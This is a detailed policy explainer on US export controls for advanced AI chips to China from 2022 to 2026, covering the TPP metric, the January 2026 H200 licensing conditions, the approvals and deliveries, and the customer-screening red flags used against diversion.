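# Security safeguards on AI chip exports and whether they can replace further export controls

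## What the United States controls and what counts as a safeguard

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most powerful AI chips, above all to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Some rules amount to a ban, while others allow a sale on conditions, for example that the seller knows who the customer is or that a laboratory tests the chips before they ship. Those conditions are safeguards, and people in Washington disagree about how much they can do. If they work well enough, the government may not need further restrictions, but if they often fail, a sale with safeguards may be little better than a sale without them.

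### Why the controls fall on chips

An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers run huge quantities of data through the model and adjust its numerical parameters, called weights, to improve its outputs. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS explained that controls should target hardware because model designs are often public or easy enough to reverse-engineer, whereas training a leading model takes large clusters of advanced chips. Developers have increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes many chips.

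Chips are also something the United States can withhold. American firms, led by Nvidia, design the best ones. Factories in Taiwan make them, but with American software and equipment.

BIS gives more than one reason for withholding the chips. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restates the original 2022 concerns that China could use advanced computing to modernise its military, improve weapons design calculations, and run mass surveillance. BIS also cites the American lead in AI as a security interest in its own right. These aims call for different levels of strictness, because a weapons laboratory might do a lot with a few hundred chips, while a company trying to overtake the leading American AI developers would want vastly more.

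### How an export control works

The United States controls AI chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications. BIS applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). Those regulations contain the Commerce Control List, which lists advanced AI chips under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090.

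A dealer who wants to ship a rack of H200s, the Nvidia chip at the centre of recent policy on China, looks up the entry that describes the goods and checks whether it requires a licence for the buyer's country. If it does, and no exception applies, the dealer must apply to BIS for one.

BIS then judges the application under a licence review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", it normally refuses; according to the Congressional Research Service, some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export. Under "case-by-case" review, it may approve. Under a presumption of approval, which BIS adopted in 2023 for many buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries, it normally approves. The government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the control list.

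The list controls items based on what they are and where they are going, while a second set of rules covers who will use them and for what. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that need a licence for goods others can buy without one, and since 2022 it has required licences for certain items bound for a supercomputer in China. Rules about use often depend on the seller's "knowledge", so they work about as well as the seller's checks on the customer. BIS publishes "red flags", circumstances that suggest a shipment may be heading for the wrong user or place. It added five in 2023 and eight more in December 2024.

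Most AI chips are shipped from outside the United States, so these controls reach them through the foreign direct product rule. *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out the tests. A chip made abroad comes under American jurisdiction if it matches one of the advanced-computing entries on the control list and is either the direct product of specified American technology or software, or made in a plant where an essential piece of equipment is such a product. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American tools, so the rule covers an H200 made in Taiwan and would also cover a comparable chip from a designer with no American connection.

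There used to be a destination test too, which was met only if the seller knew that the chip was going to a listed country, or to a company with its headquarters in an arms-embargoed one. BIS made the scope worldwide in January 2025 and kept it that way in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Jurisdiction does not by itself create a licence requirement, and many shipments between third countries still need no licence. But American law continues to apply to the chip after the first sale, so a resale to another country ("reexport") or to another owner in the same country ("in-country transfer") can require a licence as the first sale did.

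### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips belong on the list, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition, from its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count that as two operations on their data sheets, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. In practice, one multiplies the data sheet's operations per second by the bit length of the input numbers.

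For the H200 the data-sheet figure is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score just by quoting a different number format. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. If a chip's formats give different scores, BIS uses the highest. It ignores the faster rates that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros. Nvidia's sparse figure for the H200 is double the one above and would give a TPP of nearly 32,000.

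A chip falls into the most restricted category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800. The H200's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into the category if its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic that is made with modern, non-planar transistors. At a TPP of exactly 1,600, the rule covers any chip with less than about 270 square millimetres of such logic. *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (National Law Review, 2023) reports that the performance density test was meant to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by combining a larger number of small chips.

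TPP is convenient because it can be summed across chips, so a thousand H200s have a total TPP of about 15.8 million. But it measures only peak arithmetic speed and leaves out how fast a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange data with neighbouring chips, both of which matter a lot in real AI work. BIS has tried to address this gap with separate limits on the links between chips in 2022 and on memory speed in 2026.

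### From 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first controls in October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Chips with the same processing power but slower links were not covered.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links and added one for performance density. It also expanded the licence requirements to cover Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, and most countries on two further lists, D:1 and D:4. The requirements also applied anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. During 2024 BIS created a way for approved data centres to receive chips without a separate licence each time, and added controls on high-bandwidth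 memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip.

The most ambitious scheme was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Eighteen allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, got a broad exception and could buy more or less freely. China and the other arms-embargoed countries stayed under tight restriction. The remaining countries formed a middle tier with quotas. A buyer in this tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year under a light procedure. The White House put that at roughly 1,700 chips, which works out to about 15,800 TPP each, the H200's score. A company that passed a security review could get up to the equivalent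 of 320,000 advanced chips through 2027. The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models.

Chip and AI executives and European Union officials objected to the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule remained legally in place for the next eighteen months, and exporters could not always tell which earlier controls were also no longer in effect. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

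The first of the two main chip rules of 2026 loosened controls, and the second tightened them. In January, through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved applications to sell China the H200 and chips of similar or lesser power from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. In November, it began to require a licence for chips that the supplier knows will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H200s' worth, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. It also added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the countries where advanced chips generally need a licence.

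### Four routes to American compute

A company in a restricted country that wants American compute (computing capacity, owned or rented) can try to get it in four ways.

1. It can buy chips under a licence. How many it gets depends on what BIS approves, and BIS can attach whatever terms it likes to the approval.

2. It can obtain diverted chips, which went to an approved buyer or place and then moved on to one without approval. The controls already forbid this, so a new prohibition adds little and the outcome depends on whether anyone notices.

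3. It can buy through a subsidiary abroad. BIS cited credible reports in 2025 that Chinese companies had done this in a range of countries without controls. A sale of that kind has needed a licence since November 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations, and Holland & Knight (2026) reported that once BIS stopped enforcing that rule, companies asked whether the requirement still existed. It does, according to BIS guidance that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised in *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. The January 2026 rule produced an odd result here: a company in Shanghai can have its application for H200s considered case by case, while its own subsidiary in Singapore faces a presumption of denial.

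4. It can rent. Under remote access the chips stay in a data centre in another country and the customer uses them over a network. BIS decided in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concluded that until November 2026 American export controls did not stop a foreign data centre from renting to customers who could not have bought the same chips. BIS presented the new rule as *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and gave its purpose as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment.

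Some of this traffic is lawful and open. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists licensed chips among the things still available to China, and notes that some Chinese firms have been able to use advanced data centres in other countries.

The routes are worth considering separately because a safeguard that works on one may do nothing on another. A device that reports a chip's location can reveal that the chip has been moved to China, but not that a Chinese company is renting it remotely. However carefully a data centre screens its tenants, the screening won't stop a dealer from redirecting chips before delivery. A buyer who finds one route closed can also turn to another, and so make up for some of the chips or computing hours that the safeguard blocked.

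The alternative to all four is a chip made in China. BIS has treated Chinese production as part of the same problem from the start, so it restricts chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

### Safeguards, controls and what it takes to substitute

A control is a rule that forbids an export or use of chips, or requires a licence for it. A safeguard is a condition meant to make a permitted export or use safe. Many rules contain both. The January 2026 rule controls H200 sales to China by still requiring a licence for them. To have a fair chance of getting one, the exporter must show that safeguards will be in place, such as the customer screening its remote users and an independent laboratory testing the shipment. The programme for approved data centres that BIS opened in 2024 also combined the two, sparing a data centre from separate licences as long as the operator met the programme's security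 conditions.

Some terms on chip sales to China serve purposes other than security, so they are not safeguards in the sense used here. Exporters must also certify that their sales will not delay orders from customers in the United States, which protects American buyers but does little to control how the chips are used once they reach China. The 25% charge that President Trump announced with the H200 decision in December 2025, which the government collects as an import tariff, raises money.

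Safeguards of this kind depend legally on export controls, because BIS can impose terms on a seller only when the seller needs its permission. So safeguards cannot replace controls altogether. The serious version of the claim is that they can replace further controls, because BIS can get the same protection by approving sales with conditions as by refusing them or extending licensing to a new country or activity.

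For that to hold, the safeguard must leave a restricted user with no more compute than the control would, or with an increase that one can reasonably judge harmless.

In a hypothetical case, a data centre in Southeast Asia wants 10,000 H200s. If BIS refuses, a Chinese AI company gets none of them and rents the equivalent of 300 from another provider. If BIS approves the export with imperfect safeguards, the company gets the use of 500 of the 10,000 and no longer needs the other provider. The safeguards failed for 500 chips, but the company is only 200 chips better off than under a refusal, a gain of about 3.2 million TPP. Comparing the safeguards with a perfect ban would therefore overstate the damage, and counting the 9,500 chips that stayed in proper hands would not measure it at all. Whether 200 extra H200s are harmless is a separate question, and the answer is different for weapons design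 than for the race to build the best model.

A licensed sale to a customer in China will rarely pass on the first ground, since its purpose is for the customer to end up with the chips. It could pass only if each licensed chip replaced one the customer would otherwise have smuggled, rented or bought from a Chinese maker. Normally the case has to rest on harmlessness. BIS has described a looser aim for the January conditions, which is to keep the destination country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. China could gain a great deal of compute and still stay under that limit.

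## Conditions attached to chip sales to China

The conditions that BIS now attaches to chip sales to China followed a year of policy reversals. In early 2025, Nvidia's main product for the Chinese market was the H20, designed to stay within the American limits. The H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, roughly half the threshold for the most restricted category. The Trump administration halted sales anyway in April 2025, then assured Nvidia three months later that they could resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

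In December, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy H200s, which have nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. The announcement followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The government's share also increased, to the 25% that Trump gave in a social media post quoted by ArcaMax.

### How the government takes its share

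The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the 25% as a tariff on imports. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 chips, which travel to the United States before going to China. The importer pays the tariff when they arrive, and they then leave under an export licence. The tariff is based on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president act against imports that threaten national security.

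In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two tax-writing committees of Congress, object to this arrangement as "what appears to be an unconstitutional export tax system". It is also odd to treat chips as a threatening import when they are only passing through the United States.

The share also gives the government a non-security reason to approve sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. If the customs value matched the sale price, the tariff on those sales was about $600 million.

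The detour through the United States has one use as a safeguard, because a laboratory there can test every licensed H200. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS gives case-by-case review only to chips exported from the United States. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial.

### The rule of 15 January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the rule into effect the day it was published, without first seeking public comment. Exporters that meet the conditions get case-by-case review by BIS and other agencies, not a guaranteed licence. They can apply without the required certification if they promise to send it before the chips leave the country.

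| Condition | Harm it addresses | Who supplies the evidence | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | China gets the newest generation of chips | Exporter | Laboratory, then BIS |
| No delay to American orders and no loss of factory capacity | Chinese demand crowds out American buyers | Exporter | BIS |
| Exports of a chip to China at most 50% of American shipments | China builds up a stock close to the American one | Exporter | BIS |
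| No military or weapons use and no blacklisted party | Chips go to the military or to weapons work | Exporter | BIS and other agencies |
| Customer screening and a list of remote users | A barred user rents the chips | Chinese buyer, through the exporter | BIS |
| Limits on passing on trained models | A barred user gets the model without needing the chips | Chinese buyer, through the exporter | BIS |
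| Description of physical security | Intruders reach the chips or somebody removes them | Chinese buyer, through the exporter | BIS |
| Test of every shipment | The chips are more powerful than declared | Independent American laboratory | BIS, which can disqualify the laboratory |

BIS appears in every row of the last column. The rule commits BIS to routinely confirming the "relevant elements" of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. One method is an end-use check, in which American officials visit the site, but the rule does not require a visit before or after a sale.

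### Which chips qualify

A chip must be below both limits. TPP does not include memory bandwidth, which matters most when a chip is running a finished model, because the chip has to reread the model's weights from memory for each piece of text it produces.

By the manufacturers' figures, the H200 passes easily, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X only just passes, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s. BIS names both chips as examples, and it seems to have set the limits just above the MI325X's figures. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

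The exporter must also report the speed of the chip's links to other chips, its memory capacity and its peak power use, and must explain any change in the specifications since launch. That should stop a company from selling an upgraded chip under an old name. None of these three figures is capped, though, so a buyer who wants to join thousands of H200s into one large training cluster gets chips with their full link speed.

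### American supply and the 50% cap

The exporter's certification that sales to China will not delay American orders covers all of its advanced chips, and BIS can test it against order books and delivery dates. The supply condition also requires the exporter to show that the sales will not divert foundry capacity, meaning space in chip factories, from making equally or more advanced chips for American users. This is much harder to check. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so it could in principle have used the capacity for almost any new batch of H200s to make better chips for an American buyer. To show that it would not have done so, the exporter has to say what TSMC would have made instead, which outsiders have little way of knowing.

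For each chip, the 50% cap limits the total TPP exported to China and Macau to half the total shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The U.S. total includes shipments from the first commercial delivery to the date of the application.

Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that one million H200s had shipped to American customers by the time Nvidia applied:

1,000,000 × 50% = 500,000 chips

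500,000 × 15,832 = 7.916 billion TPP

The cap would allow China about 7.9 billion TPP of H200s. That is about 660 times the 12 million TPP at which BIS's November 2026 rule starts to require a licence for data centres serving Chinese companies.

The cap applies to one product at a time, so it doesn't hold China to half of America's total computing power. American companies have also bought many newer chips. If the customers in the example also owned two million B200s, their total would be about 88 billion TPP, and China's H200s would come to only 9% of it. But the cap leaves out computing power that China gets in other ways, including from smuggled, rented and domestically made chips. The cap therefore cannot guarantee BIS's aim of keeping China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

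Each model has its own cap, so sales of the MI325X do not count against the allowance for the H200. The allowance also grows as long as Americans keep buying the chip. The cap does not limit how many chips a single buyer can take, so one Chinese company could in principle buy all 500,000. The cap does prevent a product line made only for China, because a chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero. According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have already been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

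The evidence for all this comes from the exporter's own shipment records. Nvidia's records are presumably good, but a chip sold to an American cloud company may end up in a data centre abroad, in which case it should not count as American use.

### Who may use the chips

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No company on the Entity List may take part in the transaction or use the chips remotely.

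BIS depends on the "ultimate consignee", the party in China that finally receives the chips, for most of what happens after delivery. The consignee describes its know-your-customer (KYC) procedures (how it checks who its own customers are), and the exporter passes the description on to BIS. The exporter also has to describe physical security, but the rule sets no minimum standard for guards, locks or stocktaking.

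If the consignee rents out computing capacity, BIS must also receive a list of intended remote users who are in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The list may be short for a company that buys chips for its own research, but a big cloud provider has a huge and changing set of customers. The rule sets no schedule for updating the list, although BIS could write one into a licence. The consignee also relies on its customers to identify themselves, so a barred organisation that rents through an ordinary-looking company would appear on the list under that company's name.

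The rule also covers models trained on the chips. A consignee that rents out capacity needs permission from BIS to transfer such a model's weights to anyone not disclosed on the licence, and must not give a barred party remote access to the model. BIS has a good reason for this condition, since an army could use a capable model that someone else had trained. But several of China's leading developers, including Alibaba, publish model weights for anyone to download. Read strictly, the condition would forbid this for any model trained on licensed H200s. To enforce it, BIS would have to know which chips a company had used for which model. Alibaba owns many other chips, and the finished weights carry no obvious trace of the hardware used to train them.

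### Laboratory testing

Before each shipment leaves the United States, a third-party laboratory must confirm that the chips match the application by checking their TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips on American territory, and not be controlled by a company from China or another arms-embargoed country. It may not own a stake in any party to the deal or benefit from the export except through its fee.

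The laboratory may test a representative sample of the batch rather than every chip. This would probably catch a large fraud but could easily miss a small one. Suppose the laboratory tests 50 randomly chosen chips from a shipment of 10,000. If 10% of the shipment were more powerful than declared, the chance of missing all of those chips would be about 0.5% (0.9 to the power of 50). If only 1% were, the chance would be about 60%.

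How much this matters depends on how likely anyone is to try it. Nvidia would risk an enormous business by including a few better chips in a shipment, and the H200's specifications are well known. Most of the harms that critics of the sales worry about would come later, once genuine H200s are running in China. The laboratory's check doesn't address those harms, because it verifies what the chip is and not who will use it.

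### When a certification is false

The one specific sanction in the rule is that BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Exporters who relied on that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

Everything else depends on the general law. An exporter who leaves out a required certification faces the presumption of denial. An exporter who lies to BIS can lose the licence and the right to export, and can face a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. Wilful violations can bring prison sentences of up to 20 years. These are serious threats to Nvidia or AMD, so the exporter's own statements about performance and shipments are probably the most reliable part of the scheme.

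The Chinese consignee faces weaker penalties. If it gave false information about its customers, BIS can refuse it further licences or put it on the Entity List, but it cannot recover chips that are already in China. An exporter that passed on the false information in good faith may not have broken any of its own commitments. The safeguards are therefore weakest where they depend on the buyer's conduct after the sale.

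### What BIS approved

For most of 2026 the public knew little about the licences, because BIS does not normally publish them. Reuters reported in May that the government had cleared H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

Far more licensing information became public on 19 November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his authority under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the records. The Act lets the chairs and senior minority members of certain committees demand such information from the Commerce Department, as the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks describes in announcing an earlier request to Kessler. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips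 to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

The US approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, Inquisitr reported in *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. Tencent and its subsidiaries had permission for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Those four companies account for less than a third of the total.

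BIS thus approved about a quarter of what the companies had asked for, though some of the remaining applications may still have been pending. The records combine Nvidia and AMD chips, so the total is not enough to determine how close the approvals came to the 50% cap. If all of the approved chips had been H200s, American customers would need to have received at least 1.76 million H200s for the approvals to fit under the cap.

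### What reached China

The entries in the records are labeled "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes (2026) noted in its report on the approvals, so none of these figures is a count of deliveries.

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He was referring to Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

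The main obstacle by then was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but should favour Chinese processors for running models. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. The technology publication The Information reported this in July, and Reuters repeated it in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), published by AsiaOne.

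In August the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Each company had to keep most of the chips the US allowed it to buy outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, one of Reuters' sources said. Two others said that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland.

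The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October would be about 80,000 chips, which is consistent with several companies holding 10,000 each and some stock in transit. A stockpile of 600,000 would be worth $18 billion. Somebody may be holding chips that Nvidia has not yet recorded as sold, or the sources may have overestimated. The size of the stockpile matters because BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China for most export purposes since 2020. Under American law, a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has already been exported, and it needs only Beijing's permission to move to a data centre on the mainland.

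On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia has also left those sales out of its forecast.

Chinese demand continued. In late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export limits, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

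China received few licensed H200s mainly because its own government held them back, a decision Beijing can reverse without BIS approval. The year's deliveries therefore provide very little evidence about whether the American conditions work.

### When the worry is the approved buyer

Most of the conditions guard against someone other than the buyer, such as a barred company that rents the chips or an exporter that mislabels them, but many critics worry more about the buyer. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and expert witnesses at a House hearing in January doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all warned that more American chips could greatly strengthen its AI and its military. Mast told an industry audience in February that the aim should be "no Chinese military end-users", according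 to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026).

The January rule excludes military end users, which BIS defines by their activities. The term covers armed forces, police and intelligence services, and organisations whose work is meant to support military uses. The Defense Department keeps a separate, looser list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military, and the 2026 edition includes Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. The January rule does not refer to that list, so BIS could license sales to all four without breaking the rule. The approvals show that BIS and the Defense Department can judge the same customer very differently, although they did not always go against the Defense Department's view at the time. Inquisitr noted that some of the approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences.

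Even a buyer with no military customers could help the military indirectly. If Tencent moves its commercial work onto licensed H200s, it frees up other chips, which carry no American conditions on who may rent them. Screening on the H200s would not reveal this.

The rule allows Chinese developers to use licensed H200s to train the best rival AI models they can, and Beijing was letting companies import the chips for that purpose. The only protections against this harm are the performance limits and the cap.

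Critics also doubt that BIS has vetted the buyers carefully. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the Commerce Department cleared a Beijing firm called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers, though the firm had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted company. Wyden and Neal complain of approvals for "cutout" companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. Mast's committee says that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling. Three people told The Information, for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Kessler pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster. These are allegations, and some come from political opponents of the policy. If the account of New Matrix is right, though, officials who visited its office would have found reasons for doubt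 that were missing from the paperwork.

In defense of the policy, BIS has pointed to the customer screening and independent testing, and it can still refuse any application. It says the policy change serves American leadership in AI, and officials add that it is better for China to depend on American technology than to build its own. In July, Kessler also said that hardly any H200s had gone to China.

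The White House has also defended the president's freedom to decide. In January David Sacks, then its AI adviser, endorsed a post arguing that Mast's bill to restrict such exports "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". The committee later approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call (2026). The post's argument supports keeping chip sales available as a bargaining tool, but does not address what an approved buyer might do with the chips. By 2 December senators were preparing to question Lutnick about the sales, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026).

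## Screening buyers and inspecting data centres

In 2026, US licensing officers had to approve sales of H200s to Chinese companies. For most of the period since October 2022, a company in Singapore or Malaysia with no Chinese parent could buy the same chips without a licence. With no review in Washington, it was up to the sellers, through their know-your-customer checks, and the few American officials who could inspect in person to determine whether the buyer was a real cloud business or a front.

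### One order, several sellers

Suppose a data centre company in Johor, Malaysia, orders 250 servers with eight H200s each from a distributor in Singapore. The distributor orders them from a server maker in Taiwan, which buys the 2,000 chips from Nvidia. Once the servers are running, the company in Johor rents them to tenants.

Nvidia knows the server maker well and may know the final customer's name, but it delivers to the server maker. The server maker has the serial numbers and a delivery address. The distributor deals directly with the company in Johor, so it is in the best position to ask who owns the company and what the servers are for. Only the company in Johor knows whether all 250 servers arrived and who is renting them. It may not know if a tenant is passing capacity on to someone else.

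Nvidia therefore gets most of its information about the last two steps from companies that want the sale to go through. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the chain was "complicated and vast", with "sources of leakages" along the way, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee* (Decoding Fox News, 2026).

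Invoices can be a poor guide to where chips go. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, 18% of its revenue, but less than 2% of its shipments went there, according to company filings cited in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). At least roughly $21 billion of those goods must have gone elsewhere. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing, which is common and legal, but a smuggler's order would look much the same on an invoice.

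### "Knowledge" and "red flags"

A company may not go ahead with a sale if it has "knowledge" that someone has broken the export regulations or is about to. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided finding them out. An exporter cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask where the servers are going, a practice BIS calls "self-blinding" and forbids.

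A red flag obliges the seller to inquire, even though it does not prove a violation. If the seller cannot find an innocent explanation, it should either refrain from the sale or take the matter to BIS. If it ships anyway and the chips are diverted, BIS can use the red flag as evidence of knowledge.

Under BIS's general guidance, exporters need not verify what a customer tells them unless a red flag or a specific rule requires it. A distributor that received a complete form from a respectable-looking company could therefore normally ship the chips.

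The November 2026 rule on data centres made customer checks compulsory for part of the trade. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS wrote that data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including on direct or indirect ownership and control.

### BIS's checklist for AI chips

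*Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, provides most of the detail about what to check and lists eleven red flags.

BIS tells sellers to treat it as a red flag if a customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or received far more afterwards. The first controls began that month, so a new buyer might be buying for a Chinese one. But ChatGPT came out the following month and set off a worldwide rush for chips, so the red flag also fits nearly every honest new cloud company.

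Others concern addresses and identity. A customer may give only a home address for a large order, or its supposed site may be a law firm or a virtual office. It may have almost no online presence, or share an address with a blacklisted company. It may also refuse to say where its headquarters or ultimate parent company is. The final recipient on the shipping papers may be a freight forwarder with no use for AI servers.

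It is a red flag if a data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the equipment. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the order from Johor needs about 2.5 megawatts before cooling. A front company can easily rent an office, but it would struggle to show that it has a grid connection of that size. This check is less effective against a real data centre that takes delivery and later sells some of the servers.

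BIS also sets out what information sellers should collect and record. The distributor in the example should get the Johor company's business licence, line of business, headquarters location, parent company and installation address. It should also find out whether the company will use the servers itself, resell them or rent them out. The data centre should confirm in writing that it has the infrastructure and that the end user may operate there. If it rents out capacity, it should also attest that it is not training AI models for companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. Each buyer should promise to pass the same obligations on to its own customers. The export regulations require the parties to keep their transaction records for five years.

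Most of this is advice, and BIS says companies need not replace their existing certifications. It describes a visit to the data centre, or an audit by an independent third party, as "a best practice". A distributor can follow nearly all the advice from its office, but it would then be relying on the customer's statements about itself.

Since 2025, BIS has recommended extra scrutiny for data centres of at least 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts can power about 1,000 H200 servers, or 127 million TPP, if cooling is not counted. That is more than ten times the November 2026 rule's licence threshold of 12 million TPP. The Johor order, at about 32 million TPP, is well below the threshold for scrutiny but would be well above the licence threshold if Chinese companies rented all of it.

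### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

If the company in Johor belongs to a Chinese group, the sale needs a licence. Some exporters were unsure whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still enforced this requirement until 31 May 2026, when it published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS explained that it had stopped enforcing only what the AI Diffusion Rule added.

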